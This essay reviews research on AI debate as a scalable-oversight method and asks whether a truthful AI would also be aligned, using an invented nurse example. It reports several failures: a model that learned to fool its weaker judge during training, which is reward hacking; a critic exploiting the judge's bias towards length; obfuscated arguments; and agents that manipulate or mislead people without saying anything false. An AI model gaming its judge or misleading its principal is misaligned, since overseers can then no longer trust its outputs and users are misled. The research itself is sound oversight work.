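Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran human debates on tricky physics questions, and in 2020 Barnes described a problem that the honest debaters kept running into, which she called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could give a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. Both sides knew the conclusion was false, but neither could say which step was wrong. If one step in 100 is faulty, an honest debater who can only challenge a step at random will miss it 99 times in 100, and the argument will look to the judge just like a sound one of the same length.

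Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their debates, but a few quotations can usually settle a dispute about a short story. They answer more generally that judges can report low confidence when a debate is confusing. In the worst case, a judge could accept only answers that a debater has proved. That would be safer, but the judge could no longer treat a failure to refute a claim as evidence for it, which was much of debate's appeal. This approach also relies on judges knowing when they are confused, and the calibration results are least reassuring where judges feel most certain.

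In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras instead changed the rules of debate, proposing a method called prover-estimator debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe it as an attempt to reduce the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard to evaluate. The method is theoretical, and the experiments in this section all use simpler forms of debate.

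A more common worry is that rewarding a system for winning arguments will teach it to manipulate people. When an audience member raised this after the 2024 talk, Michael answered that the other debater has to point out the manipulation, and that judges can refuse to accept arguments from anyone who isn't clearly debating in good faith. This answer is reasonable if refutation works, but Arnesen and colleagues had found little sign that it did with their models. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that manipulative rhetoric shifted human verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

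The 2023 study also left out judges who already have strong opinions. Michael co-authored a later study that included some, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). In it, 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

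Most of debate's advantage came from the people with mainstream views. Consultants talked them out of correct answers in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% in debate. Sceptics improved under both procedures and finished at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant. So debate helped people with strong views, but the study doesn't establish that it helps sceptics more than a single adviser would.

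### Tests in 2026

Newer experiments have moved away from hidden stories, and their results depend heavily on who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. This is good evidence that debate can correct people, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

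The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that the weakest AI judges did 6.3 points better when the experts worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

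Elasky and colleagues suggest an explanation for the uneven results. They had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and another criticise it. A weaker judge could see the whole problem. Debate beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held for the other two pairs. With only five pairs, the explanation is a hypothesis, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on debate. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, as in Arnesen and colleagues' study two years earlier.

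The gap Michael described in 2024 between a more accurate judge and a more accurate model has begun to close. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the only measure of correctness. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against the model's solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

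In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge without a safeguard like this, but acknowledge that the limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake clearly.

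## Whether a truthful AI would also be an aligned one

In the 2024 talk, Michael said he thought alignment would still not be solved even if researchers fixed all of these problems and debate reliably produced truthful models.

### Asking the AI what to do

Michael rejects the argument that truthfulness is "alignment-complete", meaning that solving it would also solve alignment. According to this argument, debate is a method for making models truthful, and people can ask a truthful model what the right thing to do is and get a true answer.

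Michael called this a "motte and bailey", an argument in which someone makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and then carries on as if they had defended the ambitious one. Here the modest claim is that good oversight will lead a model to any conclusion that a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful human would reach. The ambitious claim is that these conclusions include ones about what someone ought to do.

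Michael objects that nobody has a training signal for such questions. Researchers could check whether judges in the short-story debates had found the truth because they had an answer key, but none exists for how a particular person should live. Moral questions may still have true answers, but developers can't show that their training rewards those answers. A model could also stay truthful by replying that it doesn't know. Michael doesn't discuss in the talk the further problem that even a model that correctly describes the right action when asked might do something else when nobody asks.

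Michael didn't say who makes this argument. The closest written version is in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center (ARC) report about getting a model to reveal information it has that people can't see, for example that someone has tampered with a security camera. But the report's proposal is more careful than the argument in the talk. According to a passage quoted in the online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, the question "How good are the consequences of action A?" is well outside the scope of the report's basic method, because judging the distant future may require concepts that people don't have yet.

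Instead, a person would use the model's truthful answers about the next 24 hours to choose whom to trust with later decisions. The default choice would be the same person a day later. Each delegate would choose the next, until a much wiser one could judge the long-term consequences.

In this scheme, the model supplies facts and people supply the judgement, so Michael's criticism doesn't really apply. However, each delegate has to pick a successor who is wiser and not just more persuasive, and if one chooses badly, everyone later in the chain is affected. One commenter worried about people who truly want to hurt others to get ahead, and about desires that people would rather not have.

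### What people say, what they want, and what they would want

An AI has intent alignment if it is trying to do what the person it acts for wants. Michael calls this person the principal. In much of today's training, the principal gives an instruction, the AI acts, and another person, the overseer, scores how well the action followed the instruction. Debate could make those scores more accurate, but the overseer still couldn't see what the principal had in mind. Michael uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between what people say they want and what they actually want.

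In an invented example, a hospital nurse asks an AI agent to find her a better-paid job and draft the application. The agent finds night shifts at a staffing agency that pay 30% more, describes them accurately and writes a good application. An overseer checks every claim and gives the work full marks. But the nurse has a small child and wanted a daytime job, which she had thought too obvious to mention.

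One remedy is to let principals do the scoring, with debate to help them. The nurse would give the night shifts a low score, and the agent would learn to look for daytime work. Michael had several objections. The first was that principals value different things, so no single debater can serve everyone. A debater has to know which arguments matter to the person judging, and a long commute might rule out a job for the nurse but not bother a colleague who likes driving.

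Training also relies on a model that stands in for the human judge. Michael thinks this makes sense for truthfulness, because people can agree on reasonable norms for weighing evidence. The 2023 debates offer a little support for this, since judges usually ruled strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, even though Michael and colleagues never told them to punish lying heavily. But a model that stands in for principals would have to represent many different people, and it might do badly on users unlike those it learned from.

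The COVID-19 study offers some evidence about such models, because Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges play people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about the disease. After reading debates, these judges were right about 78.5% of factual claims, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a persona and 70.1% for human judges. So developers can adapt a judge model to different kinds of people without making it less accurate. But beating the humans was an improvement because every claim had one fact-checked answer for everybody. If the question is which job the nurse wants, a model whose answer differs from hers is probably wrong.

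Michael's most serious objection is that people are often wrong about what they want, as anyone who has written code probably knows. Suppose the nurse gets a daytime job in hospital management, exactly as she asked, and two years later she misses her patients. One badly staffed ward had worn her down, and if she had thought about it longer, she would have asked for a transfer. But she sincerely gave the management job top marks, and training on her scores would have taught the agent to find more jobs like it.

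Michael calls this the idealization gap, the difference between what people think they want and what they would want on good reflection. The best overseer would be the nurse as she would be after that reflection, but this ideal self, in Michael's words, "simply doesn't exist". The gap also makes manipulation possible, because an agent could earn the same top marks by persuading her to want whichever job was easiest to find.

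### When the true answer depends on who is asking

An earlier version of this problem appears in the 2023 debate paper, under "Considerations on Ground Truth". In the experiments, the correct answer was whichever one the question's writer had marked correct. If a question was vague or contained a mistake, the debaters and the judge had to work out what the writer had probably meant.

A deployed system would answer its users' own questions. Michael and colleagues point out that the right answer to an ambiguous question then depends on the user's situation, values and reasons for asking. A debater could get this information from a user profile, infer it from cues, or ask for it. They suggest that debaters might need to question the judge before committing to an answer. In AmbigQA, Michael and others listed the plausible readings of a question and answered each one, but a user usually wants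 the answer to only one.

They also warn that a debater could manipulate the judge into accepting a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's interests. For example, the nurse might ask which of two jobs is better. If a debater persuades her that "better" means "better paid", then the night-shift job really is the correct answer, and she could check every later claim without noticing anything wrong.

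This makes it harder to separate truth from values as neatly as Michael did in the talk. People can use shared norms of evidence to settle what happened in a short story, but to settle which job is better, they first have to decide what "better" means, which depends on what the nurse values.

### Specification sandwiching

Michael had no solution to the idealization gap but proposed a way to study it, called specification sandwiching. In ordinary sandwiching, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes, expert evaluation provides the ground truth. Michael's version has no such expert, and the person who needs help is a principal who hasn't thought hard about what they want:

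1. The principal can judge their immediate preferences, which may differ from what they would want on reflection.
2. The principal writes a specification of what they want, which may not capture even those preferences.
3. A second AI takes the principal through a "reflection protocol", a process meant to help them understand what they want and how to say it.
4. The principal revises the specification, and an oversight method such as debate helps to align the first AI with the new version.

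The second AI might ask the nurse what her worst days at work had in common. She might then realise they were all on the same ward and ask the agent to look for a transfer. Michael said none of this would be easy. Researchers would need to decide what counts as manipulation and what as edification, and then find technical ways to prevent manipulation.

An audience member asked where the ground truth would come from and how anyone would know that the new specification was better. Michael answered that it should be better in the principal's own judgment once the process is over. The nurse should be able to look back and say that she had been badly mistaken about what she wanted. Michael acknowledged that someone could be manipulated into saying this, but argued that anyone who thinks progress is possible has to believe that a person can say it and be right. Researchers should therefore work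 out when people would be mistaken to say it, and design the process to avoid those cases.

This answer is still partly circular. The process changes the nurse and then relies on her changed opinion to show that the change was good. People who join cults also say that they finally see things clearly. Michael's restriction is meant to exclude such cases, but identifying them requires a standard other than the person's final approval, and he doesn't offer one. Progress would be impossible if people couldn't get this right, which is a reason to hope they can but not evidence that they can.

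Still, the answer makes the problem easier to study, because researchers can test a process for manipulation without knowing what the nurse ought to want. They could, for instance, secretly instruct some of the reflection AIs to steer people towards a specification chosen at random. (This test is not part of Michael's proposal.) Suppose 90 out of 100 people approve of their new specification after an honest process, and 85 out of 100 do after a rigged one. If someone approves, and the two processes were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the process was honest is

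90 / (90 + 85) ≈ 51%.

Researchers would then learn almost nothing from approval. If only 30 people approved after the rigged process, the figure would be 75%. Even a good result wouldn't show that the nurse had found out what she ideally wants, but a bad one would be a reason to reject the process.

Searches found no published test of specification sandwiching, and no public statement by Michael about either gap since the move to Meta. The csauthors bibliography, which runs to October 2025, lists three papers dated after the month of the move, with titles about data contamination, the automation of remote work, and biological risk. Michael's website still lists scalable oversight and agent alignment as research interests. The fourth step of the experiment also relies on methods that are not yet routine. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no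 documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Truthfulness as practice for alignment

Truthfulness could be worth working on first even if it isn't enough for alignment. Hilton (2022), then at OpenAI, argued for it in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* as practice for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Hilton wanted language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The rough target was that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use would not be negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system would fail to elicit one in ten exchanges.

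Hilton argues that the two problems have a similar structure. In both, training on human approval eventually stops working, rare failures matter, and good behaviour in training may not carry over to real use. Hilton expected that reaching the target would require some form of debate, among other methods. Michael's own research fits this programme well, and nothing in the talk counts against it.

They would probably disagree about how much the practice covers. Hilton chose falsehoods partly because they are less ambiguous than other failures, such as being unhelpful. But much of that ambiguity comes from not knowing what the user wants, which is the specification gap. A developer could meet Hilton's target without making much progress on that gap.

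One commenter on the post worried that developers would get honest answers 98% of the time and conclude that alignment was 98% solved, when the remaining cases were nearly all of the difficulty. Hilton accepted that people might overstate their results this way. Hilton also mentioned the argument from ARC's report that eliminating negligent falsehoods might "in some sense" be enough for alignment, but the case for practice doesn't depend on this argument.

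Some later work on debate avoids the ambitious claim by limiting the questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government body UK AISI, sets out what a developer would need to show before using a debate-trained system for AI research inside the company. The institute describes debate as a way to solve part of the alignment problem. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements and assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. This removes many of the hard cases, but a researcher who asks for faster code may still forget to specify what the code mustn't break.

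### Misleading people without saying anything false

*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is more pessimistic. It responds to Evans and colleagues' proposal to hold AI systems to narrow truthfulness, which forbids only false statements. The post argues that this standard looks achievable but won't prevent manipulation. Broad truthfulness, which also forbids misleading people, might prevent it, but would be at least as hard to achieve as intent alignment.

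The argument against the narrow standard is that a system with a reason to mislead people will find ways to do it without stating falsehoods. If someone trained the chess program AlphaZero never to give checkmate with its queen, ordinary players would still lose to it. Similarly, the agent can mislead the nurse without lying. Suppose she wrongly believes that every agency job comes with a pension. The agent truthfully tells her that a job is with an agency, and she concludes that it has a pension. The post's author expects that adopting such a standard soon would do more harm than good, partly because people might trust a system more if it never lied, but concedes that the post shows only that this is plausible.

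A different problem with the broad standard is that almost any true statement misleads someone about something. The post's example is the remark that Steve is the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game. A listener will guess many other things about Steve from this, some of them wrong. Whether the remark is misleading depends on which of those guesses matter to the listener. A system that has to avoid misleading people therefore has to know what they care about, which is much of what intent alignment requires.

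Michael agrees with a good deal of this. The claim that debaters can't choose relevant arguments without knowing the principal's values and the 2023 paper's warning about framing both rest on the same idea. But the post calls truthfulness an inefficient use of research talent, while allowing that some work on it is worthwhile, whereas Michael wants much more investment in debate. Truthfulness also has a specific use in specification sandwiching, because once the nurse has decided what she wants, she still needs accurate information about whether the agent's work matches it.

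The post also describes a catch-22 that applies to Michael's experiment. A system can't reliably avoid misleading people unless it understands them well, but a capable system that understands them well can also predict when they will check what it says. The AI that helps the nurse reflect would need to know her well enough to ask useful questions, and that knowledge would also help it steer her.
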